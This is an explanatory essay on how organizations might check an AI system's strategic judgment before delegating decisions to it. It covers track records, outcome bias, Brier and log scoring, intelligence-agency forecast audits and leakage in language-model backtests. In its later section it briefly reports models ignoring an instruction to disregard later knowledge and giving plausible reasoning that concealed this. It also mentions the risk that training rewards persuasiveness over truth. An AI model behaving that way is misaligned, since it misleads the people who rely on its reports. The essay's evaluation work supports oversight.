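# Verifying an AI system's strategic judgment before delegating to it

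## What makes strategic judgment hard to verify

Strategic judgment means choosing among large, hard-to-reverse courses of action under uncertainty, such as entering a market, buying a competitor, or making a treaty. Companies and governments have long found it hard to tell which of their people are good at this. Organizations now face the same difficulty with AI systems, because they have begun to ask these systems for strategic advice and some may let them decide.

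The directors of a firm that makes industrial pumps might ask an AI system whether to buy their closest rival, giving it both companies' accounts and ten years of market data. If the system recommends the purchase, the directors are taking advice if they weigh the recommendation and then vote, but delegating if the system's choice takes effect without a person deciding the matter afresh. The line can blur in practice, since a board that approves every recommendation in five minutes is using very little judgment of its own.

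Prudent directors would ask for a track record before delegating. A track record is a dated list of judgments that an adviser committed to before anyone knew the outcomes, scored under a rule chosen in advance. Without the dates, an adviser can claim foresight after the fact. If nobody chose the rule in advance, the directors can also redefine success, for example by deciding three years later that the goal of a disappointing merger was to acquire the rival's engineers.

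Weather forecasters have track records that can be checked against outcomes. Such a record is hard to build for acquisitions because the decisions are rare, their results come late and also depend on other factors, and nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option.

### The pressure to delegate

Organizations may not wait for a track record before delegating to an AI system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push firms to hand over authority as AI systems improve. They expect these systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and resource allocation, so a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that cede control, and investors will move their money to those rivals. Closer supervision may not help, because the work happens too fast and on too large a scale for people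 to follow.

This argument from incentives assumes that the AI systems will in fact make better decisions. A firm can check that within weeks for routine work, but not for strategy. It may still feel pressure to delegate strategy, because a competitor that has replaced its planning department reports lower costs the next quarter, while the harm from its bad acquisitions takes years to show. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like this one for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The pressure to delegate strategy doesn't require such progress, since executives can hand decisions to the systems they already have.

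Executives give mixed answers about how much they intend to delegate to AI. ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them* covers a survey by the software company TeamViewer, in which more than six in ten executives said they would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight. Only four in ten IT decision-makers said the same. Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems, found in its 2026 survey of chief executives that 51% keep humans in the loop on business-critical decisions, and that 34% have AI recommend and humans approve. Both companies sell technology to businesses, and neither survey shows how often firms have let AI make a decision as large as an acquisition.

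A premature handover may also be hard to reverse. The Forethought essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a risk of "trust lock-in". People trust tools that others have adopted, which leads to more adoption, so a mediocre system that arrives early can stay in use after better ones exist.

### Rare decisions, late results

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein started from opposite views of experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them. Firefighters and neonatal nurses often have both. In a later interview, McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, Klein said that mergers and market entry do not really meet the first condition, though he thought they had enough structure for executives to listen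 to their intuitions. Kahneman was more wary of intuition, especially when a problem is nearly unique.

Those conditions concern how a person acquires skill. An AI system might acquire it differently, by reading about thousands of past mergers. But because such decisions are rare, it is also harder to check whether a system has the skill, however it learned.

How many decisions would a check need? Intuition is a poor guide to that. Kahneman and Klein recall a study from 1969 in which methodologists and statisticians, two of them authors of statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes by feel and chose badly. So it is better to compute. Suppose, generously, that somebody can mark each of the pump firm's big decisions as right or wrong. The directors want to tell a skilled adviser from a coin flip. They use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that a mere coin would fool them one time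 in twenty. They also want 80% statistical power, meaning that a truly skilled adviser should pass four times in five. If the adviser is right with probability p, the number of independent decisions they need is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For an adviser who is right 55% of the time, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.05. Squaring the fraction gives an n of about 780.

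| Adviser is right | Decisions needed | Years, at four large decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | about 780 | about 195 |
| 60% of the time | about 194 | about 49 |
| 70% of the time | about 47 | about 12 |

Halving the adviser's edge over a coin roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it. With too few decisions, the directors usually can't tell whether the adviser is better than a coin. After five years the firm has 20 decisions, and the adviser must get at least 15 right before the directors can rule out a coin. An adviser who is right 70% of the time reaches 15 in about 42% of such five-year runs. One who is right 55% of the time does so in about 6%, compared with 2% for the coin.

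An AI system can build a track record faster than a human director because it can advise hundreds of firms, while a director sits on only a few boards. If 200 firms each made four large decisions a year with a model's advice, there would be 800 decisions to evaluate within twelve months. But those decisions may not be independent tests of the model's judgment. If it tells 200 manufacturers to buy their rivals during the same boom, the purchases will tend to succeed or fail together, and the number of separate tests may be closer to a handful.

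Strategic judgment is also hard to verify because results arrive slowly. Researchers commonly follow a merger for three years before they judge it, but developers replace AI models within months. By the time the pump firm knows how its purchase turned out, the system that recommended it has probably gone out of use, and the directors have to guess how much of its record carries over to its successor. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) draws a related contrast between building technology, where empirical feedback is typically good, and work such as policy development or geopolitical strategy, where it is poorer.

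### Other causes, and the option nobody took

Suppose the pump firm buys its rival, and three years later its profits are up by a fifth. In the meantime, steel has become cheaper and a foreign competitor has closed. *Evidence on the Long-Run Effects of Mergers*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that because returns arrive slowly, it is hard to tell how much of them comes from the merger rather than from other corporate events or market movements.

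Some of those other causes add bias as well as noise. A full order book makes directors bolder about acquisitions and also raises later profits, so acquisitions and profits would be correlated even if the acquisitions achieved nothing. This is called confounding, where a third factor affects both the decision and the outcome, so their association misstates the decision's effect. A forecast of profits "if the firm buys" can reflect the same confounding, so it is a mistake to read it as a forecast of what buying would do.

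Acting on a judgment can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself. Similarly, if a firm cuts a product line's budget because its AI system expects the line to fail, the cut may cause the failure that appears to confirm the prediction.

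These difficulties arise because nobody observes the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had the firm chosen otherwise. If the pump firm's shares fall after the merger, they might have fallen further without it.

*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) studies takeover contests in which at least two companies bid for the same target, and uses the losing bidders to estimate how the winners would have done without the deal. The main sample has 112 winners and 121 losers among US-listed companies from 1985 to 2012. The share returns of winners and losers moved closely together in the three years before the contest, which is the main reason to accept the comparison. In the three years after the merger, winners trailed losers by about 24%.

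The usual measures did not reveal this. Malmendier and colleagues found that the market's reaction to the same winners on announcement was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Measured against ordinary benchmarks over the long run, the winners looked slightly better than average, but again the difference was not significant. A board that compared its company's performance with the market's would therefore have seen no sign of a problem.

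The method has three limits as a way to verify an adviser. It covers only contested mergers, and the researchers say they can't draw conclusions about others. Such contests are also rare, with only 112 in 28 years of deals, or four a year across the whole stock market. And because the result is an average over many buyers, it can't establish whether the system that recommended the pump firm's merger judged well, though it gives reason to be suspicious of the merger if a competing bidder appears.

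### Good decisions that end badly

Even a perfectly measured outcome would be an unreliable guide to the quality of the decision behind it. A purchase with a 75% chance of success is a good bet at the right price, but it still fails one time in four. People know this in principle but find it hard to apply. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the rater already has all the information the decision-maker had.

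People tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this in five experiments with students. In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although they were given the same odds both times. That experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

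In the experiment closest to delegation, Baron and Hershey asked students whether they would let a fellow student choose a deck of cards for them, where drawing a red card would pay both of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student picked the mystery deck, won, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another, the student picked the decks in the same order but lost both times. A red card from the mystery deck is some evidence that it holds many reds, so the student who switched after winning made a mistake, while the one who switched after losing chose sensibly. Of the 29 participants who read about the wins, 13 became more willing to hand over the decision and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

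Kahneman sees the same thing in companies. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, he said that the selection of leaders favors lucky risk-takers, and that hindsight then makes other people trust those leaders' intuition more. An AI system would presumably gain trust in the same way if the first acquisition it recommended went well.

Outcomes are still some evidence of good judgment. Baron and Hershey allow that when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, the result can be evidence of it, and that people can learn the odds from a run of similar decisions. Directors who cannot fully inspect a system's reasons should therefore give results some weight, but only a little for a single merger. If they think the system is equally likely to be right 70% of the time or 50% of the time, one success should raise their confidence in the 70% figure from 50% to 58%.

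### Scoring the reasoning or the forecasts

Besides the outcome, an evaluator can score the reasoning that led to a decision, or the separate forecasts on which the decision rests.

The pump firm's directors could check the reasoning in an AI system's memo on the day it arrives. Kahneman suggested to McKinsey Quarterly that directors go through a checklist about process before they approve a decision. They would check whether the information comes from several independent sources or from one source repeated, where every number comes from, and whether the leader's known opinion has swayed the others. Such a checklist can catch a careless argument, but it can't establish that a careful one is correct. Kahneman also observes that people feel confident when they can build a coherent story, however poorly it is grounded. An AI system can produce coherent stories in any quantity, so a fluent memo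 is a bad proxy for the quality of judgment the directors care about. Forethought adds that a training process that favors whatever people find helpful could produce persuasiveness instead of truth.

Forecasts are easier to check than whole decisions. The case for buying the rival depends on forecasts, for example that the competition authority will approve the deal within a year, that at least 80% of the rival's largest customers will renew their contracts, and that the combined firm will save $40 million by the second year. An adviser can put a probability on each, and each turns out true or false, some within months. One merger yields a dozen such forecasts, so results accumulate faster.

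Scoring a system's forecasts doesn't test how it chooses between options. A system could assign accurate probabilities to every question about an acquisition and still recommend the wrong choice, because it gave too little weight to the risk of bankruptcy or never considered licensing the rival's design instead of buying the company. Forecast scores also don't test the choice of which questions to ask. A good forecasting record therefore supports only one part of a claim to strategic judgment, the part for which exact scoring methods exist.

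### How to score a probability

The most common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Evaluators average it over questions, and lower is better. Suppose the system gives an 80% chance that a regulator will approve a merger. If the regulator approves it, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its scores are exactly twice as large, which explains published scores above 1.

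The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that statisticians write scores either as rewards or as penalties. Written as a penalty with natural logarithms, the score for the 80% forecast is 0.22 if approval comes and 1.61 if it doesn't. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most near certainty. The penalty for a wrong forecast of 99% is 0.98 under Brier and 4.61 under the logarithmic rule, and for a wrong forecast of 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite. That severity makes the logarithmic score suitable for decisions in which a small chance of disaster matters a great deal.

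Both are strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term: a rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, and only by stating that one. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is

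q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster has no influence over it. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.28 if they report 80%.

Plausible scoring rules can fail this test. Suppose the pump firm scored its advisers by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring it. An adviser who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so but only 0.40 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

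A good average score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If 30 of 100 proposed mergers meet their savings targets, an adviser who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them, and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A better adviser gives 50 of the mergers a 50% chance, of which 25 succeed, and the other 50 a 10% chance, of which five succeed. This adviser is also calibrated and scores 0.17. An optimist who sorts the mergers into the same two groups but gives them chances of 90% and 70% discriminates equally well but scores 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Directors could still use the optimist's ranking if they had enough past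 cases to correct the probabilities.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Gneiting and Raftery warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they come from exactly the same set of situations. An adviser with a Brier score of 0.10 on routine domestic approvals may be less able than one with 0.20 on hostile cross-border bids. Meteorologists adjust for this with a "skill score", which measures a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast, usually the historical average, as a share of the improvement a perfect forecaster would achieve. With the 30% success rate as the reference, the better adviser on the 100 mergers achieved 19% of the possible improvement. However, skill scores are generally not proper, and the incentive to shade one's forecasts fades only when the number of questions is large.

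## How intelligence agencies scored their own analysts

Governments employ strategic intelligence analysts to judge foreign situations. An analyst might report that a president will probably survive the year, or that two armed groups are unlikely to merge, and ministers weigh such judgments before they act. Much like an AI adviser, the analysts give written advice but don't make the decisions. The few attempts to score their work are therefore the closest human precedent for checking an AI adviser.

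Most intelligence organizations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know how good they are or in which direction they tend to err, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. The best-documented exception is the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from one of its divisions, where 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa. The forecasts came from reports dated March 2005 to December 2011.

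### From prose to scoreable forecasts

A Brier score needs a probability and a clear outcome, and most intelligence reports contain neither. The Canadian division assigned probabilities while drafting its reports. Analysts classified each judgment as a plain forecast, a conditional forecast ("if X happens, then Y is likely") or an explanation of something past or present, and a manager had the final say. The division then gave each plain forecast one of nine values out of ten: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 or 10. For example, one analyst thought it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, which the division recorded as 1. "Almost certain" became 9. If the text said only that something "could" or "might" happen, the division considered it too vague to number.

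Two experts from outside the division later determined what had happened. Each coded a separate set of forecasts, but as a check both also coded the same 50, and they agreed on 90% of them. When a forecast gave no deadline, the time frame of the report served as the deadline.

The numbers stayed in internal drafts, and senior government officials read only the words. This is risky because people attach different numbers to the same words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of success. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean favorable odds.

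Official scales for probability words reduce the confusion within one agency, but they differ between countries. Under *Analytic Standards*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. The Canadian division used "almost certain" to mean 90%. In the Dutch armed forces, "likely" covers 60–90%, according to *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025).

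When finished reports give forecasts in words rather than numbers, researchers can also score them by asking readers what probability each forecast implies. MITRE, a US research organization, used this method on ten publications, including the key judgments of two declassified National Intelligence Estimates. Events described in stronger language happened more often. But the scores partly reflect how readers interpret the wording, so it is better to get the probability from the author on the day of writing.

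### What the scores showed

Mandel and Barnes report that 94% of the Canadian analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50%. In about 94% of random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts had given a higher probability to the one that happened. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240, so the analysts achieved 69% of the possible improvement over that baseline. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

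The analysts were also well calibrated. Their errors were mostly due to underconfidence, with probable events happening more often than they had forecast and improbable events less often. The typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was 12.7 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes found that they could shrink it to 4.6 points by moving each forecast to another step on the division's own scale, for instance from 75% to 90% and from 10% to zero. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had used to fit it, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

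Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts become cautious when they have to defend their judgments to skeptical managers and ministers. Training may also contribute. Mandel and Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that US agencies warn analysts about overconfidence but almost ignore underconfidence, which makes reports less informative. An agency has to score its analysts to know which of the two to warn them about.

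The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20%. But Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the two groups faced comparable questions. Tetlock's experts often had to look five years ahead or more, whereas 59% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts rated the difficulty of each question, but only afterwards, when hindsight could have made the outcome look obvious.

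In a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy questions explained the result. If so, the forecasts analysts made with near certainty should have been the best at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, but they were worse at it than the rest. The "key judgments", which analysts place at the head of a report, scored as well as the other forecasts. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It doesn't show that the analysts could forecast accurately five years ahead, which is closer to what a company needs when it buys a competitor.

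Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the Brier score treats missing a catastrophe like any other error. Suppose an analyst gives each of 200 possible wars a 5% chance, and one of them breaks out. The analyst's average score is an excellent 0.007, even though the government was unprepared for the war.

### The judgments nobody could score

The 1,514 scored forecasts make up only 39% of the judgments in the original Canadian study.

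| What happened to the judgment | Approximate number | Share of all 3,881 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 1,514 | 39% |
| Explanation, not a forecast | 980 | 25% |
| Conditional forecast | 580 | 15% |
| Too vague to receive a number | 370 | 10% |
| Numbered, but the outcome was ambiguous | 380 | 10% |
| Left out for other reasons | 48 | 1% |

Mandel and Barnes checked whether the vague and ambiguous forecasts could overturn their result. Counting unclear outcomes as partial or unknown raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090, and instead treating every "could" and "might" as a 50% forecast raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still good. In the follow-up, however, 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts (44%) were uncodable, so vague language was a significant problem.

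The unscored judgments may have mattered most. Among the scored forecasts, discrimination was about equally good on more and less important questions, but that comparison doesn't cover the judgments left out. A minister who is considering sanctions needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if the government imposes them, and a plan to weaken an insurgency depends on an explanation of why people join it. Analysts may also resort to "could" when a question is hard, in which case the vague forecasts would be less accurate than the clear ones. The Canadian record is therefore good evidence about short-term forecasts of what will happen, but weak evidence about the advice that bears most directly on a choice.

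Some of the missing judgments could have been scored. In *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, Friedman and Zeckhauser include judgments about the current state of the world among the estimates agencies should check. An analyst can put a probability on whether a country has already restarted a weapons program, and later evidence may settle it. The same applies to an adviser's belief that a takeover target has already lost its largest customer.

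### A tournament with common questions

Analysts who write their own reports also choose their own questions, so their scores are hard to compare. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, avoided this problem with a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on the same geopolitical questions. Forecasters could revise their answers until each question's closing date.

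A group from the University of Pennsylvania won the contest. Its leaders, among them Barbara Mellers and Tetlock, analyzed two years of the contest in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), during which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts, counting revisions, about 199 events. The group also ran controlled experiments and found that training in probabilistic reasoning and working in teams both improved accuracy. Teams did about 10% better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

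Before the tournament, Mellers and her colleagues were unsure whether anyone could develop skill at such questions. Individual differences in accuracy turned out to be surprisingly consistent over time. If accuracy had been mostly luck, the leaders of one period should have fallen back toward the average in the next. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* adds that the better forecasters answered more questions, deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often.

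That stability makes a track record a useful guide to whom to trust next year. It may not extend to an AI system whose developer has replaced the model since the system was scored. The participants were also above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the tournament doesn't show how stable skill is among ordinary staff.

Tetlock and Mellers report that the best tournament teams had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts over similar time frames. They also cite a newspaper column's report that the tournament's methods had beaten the US intelligence community's own forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe how the agencies nevertheless struggled to bring crowd forecasts into their analysis in the following years. Perry World House (2022), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that agencies write probabilities and forecasts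 into their guidelines for analysts. Four years later, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) were still arguing for forecasting as a complement to the agencies' established methods in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*.

### Rating the process instead

The established approach in the United States is to judge how analysts reason and write. It grew out of the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, and in 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its nine "tradecraft" standards require analysts, for example, to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically. Evaluators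 rate a report on most of these standards as poor, fair, good or excellent.

One of the nine standards requires "accurate judgments and assessments". Evaluators apply it by rating a judgment as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", not by comparing the report with events, so they can do it on the day the report appears. The directive itself calls for the most accurate judgment possible on the available information, worded clearly enough that someone could check it later.

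The agencies have serious reasons for this approach. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015) quotes Thomas Fingar, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, who holds that strategic analysis should aim to identify the most important streams of development rather than to predict. Process ratings are also available immediately, and managers can use them for training. A good warning may lead a government to prevent the event, which makes the forecast look wrong. Manger and van der Weide also mention less noble motives, since published scores could reveal an agency's abilities to its adversaries and expose the agency to public criticism.

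Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives another reason to value process. Scenario planning brings experts and decision makers together to think, and they lose that benefit if they only receive a number. This is a good reason to do the exercise, but it doesn't show that rating the resulting paper measures good judgment. The ratings would at least have to be consistent across evaluators and correlate with accuracy.

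In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested how closely raters agreed. They trained 15 people with experience of marking essays, then had each rate the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 is poor, a single rater's marks reached 0.37. The average of three raters reached 0.61, and the average of all 15 reached 0.90. The official procedure uses two raters and a third who checks their work, so it may be reasonably consistent, although real reports are harder to judge than the ones in this study.

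Raters can agree and still be measuring the wrong thing. Several raters in the experiment complained of "box-ticking". One said that the scale rewarded headings that separated kinds of information, even when the author had separated them badly. Another had seen reports score highly without answering the question. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) explains that this problem is hard to rule out because nobody has an independent gold standard for the quality of a report. He also notes that if evaluators add up the marks, a report with terrible logic can still earn a high total. An earlier study, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, found that the ratings broadly matched the opinions of experts who used another method, but those experts were also judging reasoning, so the match is not evidence about outcomes.

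Manger and van der Weide compared ratings with outcomes more directly. They rated 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces on seven of the US standards, then checked whether the predicted events had happened. Higher ratings went with better Brier scores, but the correlation was only −0.36 (negative because a lower Brier score is better). Reports with forecasts on the right side of 50% had clearly higher ratings than those with forecasts on the wrong side, but about a quarter of the successful forecasts came from poorly rated reports. The ratings for sourcing, separating assumptions from evidence, considering alternatives and relevance did not correlate significantly with the Brier score.

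The ratings are therefore somewhat informative about forecasting skill, though probably less than the correlation of −0.36 suggests. The researchers rated the reports after the forecast deadlines had passed, so knowing the outcomes may have influenced their ratings, as it did for the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments. The analysis also left out more than half of the available assessments because nobody could verify them. The correlation may also arise because able trainees both write careful reports and forecast well. An AI system can write a fluent memo for any conclusion, so it might write well without forecasting well, and a high rating would be weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it is for a trainee.

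### What an organization can copy

The pump firm could easily adopt the Canadian practice. If a strategy paper warns that the takeover "could run into regulatory trouble", no outcome would prove it wrong. The directors can require the author, whether a person or an AI system, to give the probability of a specific event instead, such as a 35% chance that the competition authority will open an in-depth investigation by June 30. Someone outside the planning department can then check in July whether the authority opened one. Twenty papers a year with ten such claims each would yield 200 scored judgments, though they would not all be independent.

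The version that the directors read should show the numbers next to the words. The firm should also record how many of a paper's important claims can't be scored, because an adviser can protect a good average by being vague about the hard questions. For the same reason, the directors should choose some of the questions themselves, including a few that will take years to resolve, and list in advance the disasters they want to track separately from the average. The paper should also include a conditional forecast for each option under consideration, even though the firm will only be able to score the one for the option it takes.

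If the directors ask their planning staff and the AI system the same questions on the same day, before either sees the other's answers, they can compare the two scores without guessing whose questions were harder.

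## Backtests of language models on past inflation and past events

An organization that starts scoring an AI system's forecasts today may wait years for a useful record. Backtesting seems to avoid this wait, because a tester can ask the system to judge past situations as if their outcomes were unknown and score the answers at once. The danger is temporal leakage, in which the system has information from after the supposed forecast date. A language model learns from text written up to its training cutoff, and that text describes the outcomes of many past situations.

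Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and two universities measured how misleading this can be. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo forecast US inflation both live and in a backtest. For the live test, they asked the model every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025 for consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next 12. For the backtest, they sent almost the same request in October 2025, but told the model to assume that it was a particular day between January 2019 and April 2024 and to use no later information. The model had no internet access in either test. They compared its forecasts with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily estimates of current inflation.

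The backtest treats April 2023 as the model's training cutoff, which separates months the model could have learned about from months it couldn't. The table covers forecasts for the current month. The mean squared error is the average squared gap between forecast and actual inflation, so lower is better.

| | Backtest before cutoff (Jan 2019–Apr 2023) | Backtest after cutoff (May 2023–Apr 2024) | Live (May 2024–Jun 2025) |
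|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, mean squared error | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Cleveland Fed, mean squared error | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio of the two | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, wrong direction | 24% of months | 67% | 54% |
| Cleveland Fed, wrong direction | 18% of months | 8% | 15% |

Inflation swung widely before 2023 and then settled, so errors from different periods are hard to compare directly. Alam and colleagues therefore prefer the ratio of the model's error to the Cleveland Fed's. That ratio was about two in the months the model could have learned about and seven in the live test, where the model did no better than chance at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. Its live forecasts for the following year also barely changed from month to month, whatever inflation did.

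One set of answers points directly to leakage. When the economists told the model that it was May 2021 and asked it to forecast inflation a year later, 17.5% of its forecasts were 8.6%, although inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. The actual figure for May 2022 was 8.5%.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its errors are no guide to how well current systems forecast inflation. But the problem with the method remains, because anyone who had seen only the first column of results would have expected the model to come much closer to the Cleveland Fed in live use than it did.

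### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, test whether a model's forecasts of past events rely on knowledge of what happened, without needing live forecasts. They give the model the same economic statistics twice and change only the dates. One prompt says that today is May 15, 2005, gives the current interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. The other uses the same numbers but says that today is February 15, 2030. Both tell the model not to use any knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from the statistics provided. If the model follows this instruction, it has the same information both times and its two sets of forecasts should be similar. If they differ, the model has probably used the real date to recall what happened around 2005.

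The economists ran the test for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 on three models that anyone can download: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of three variables. Every model failed on every variable, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

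The models' explanations often didn't reveal this. The statistics for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted these numbers as the start of a recession, but with the date changed to 2030, they treated rising inflation as the greater risk. DeepSeek-V3.1's argument for a recession often seemed quite logical by itself, and Eliseev and Seleznev became suspicious only because the same model argued differently when the same numbers were dated 2030.

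A second version of the test moves the knowledge limit up to the forecast date and can also detect what the economists call context bias. A model has read a lot about the policies and public debates of 2005 but has much less background on the months after its training. It could therefore do better in a backtest than in live use even if it never drew on a later outcome. All three models failed this test too, though this version can't separate context bias from leakage.

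A model can fail the test without leakage, because it may react to dates for other reasons. Qwen3's growth forecasts did vary with the month in the prompt. But when the economists compared forecasts across many future dates, the differences were mostly much smaller than those between real and fake dates. The test can also miss leakage, because the same later information could influence both sets of forecasts.

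### How later information gets into a backtest

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined published tests of AI forecasting and found several sources of leakage besides memory. They also doubt that good scores on such tests carry over to real forecasting, even without leakage.

Sometimes the fact that a question can already be graded reveals its answer. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester could use this question in 2025 because the Queen died in 2022. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no". If she were still alive, the tester couldn't grade the question yet. Similarly, if a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can already be graded in 2024, the answer must be "yes".

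Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues. Testers can fix it by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test, but this leaves fewer questions.

A different problem arises when testers write questions from news reports after the events. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the question suggests that it happened. To measure how much such wording reveals, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions, without giving it any news to consult. They report accuracies above 80% on yes/no questions in their main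 text, and up to 80% in their appendix on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On questions from two forecasting websites, the accuracy was only 55% and 59%.

Testers can add a second version of each question, altered so that the opposite answer is correct, but the questions remain strangely specific. A backtest built from news reports would also contain too few failed companies. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a tester who works from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn, for which the correct answer is zero.

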